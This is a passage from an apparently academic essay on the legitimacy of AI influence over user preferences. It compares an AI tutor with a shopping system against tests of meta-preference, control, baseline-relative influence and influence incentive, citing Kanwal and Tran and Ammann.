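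A variation on the tutor's case is also a problem for those tests. A child whose parents insist on physics lessons may have no wish to like physics and no way to leave. The change in the child's preferences would then fail the tests of meta-preference and control, yet most people would be glad if the lessons succeeded. Their approval rests mainly on the norms of teaching and the accuracy of what the child learns. Ammann's wish to test the idea of legitimacy on education seems well founded.

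Bounded influence separates the AI tutor from the shop only if the designers choose a different baseline for each. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system should perhaps be compared with a human tutor. If a human tutor would have sparked the same interest, the AI tutor's measured influence is zero, while the shop's is 5 points against a baseline with no alerts. This result matches most people's intuition, but only because the designers had already decided that teaching is an acceptable influence. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is also inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

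We also can't distinguish the two by checking for an influence incentive. A tutor whose owner charges by the lesson gains from the pupil's enthusiasm, just as the shop gains from the shopper's.

The meta-preference test requires an answer given before the preference changed. A company could ask new users which interests they would like to develop, which they would like to avoid, and what kinds of persuasion they would accept. If it waits three months to ask, the shopper may sincerely remember always wanting the trainers.
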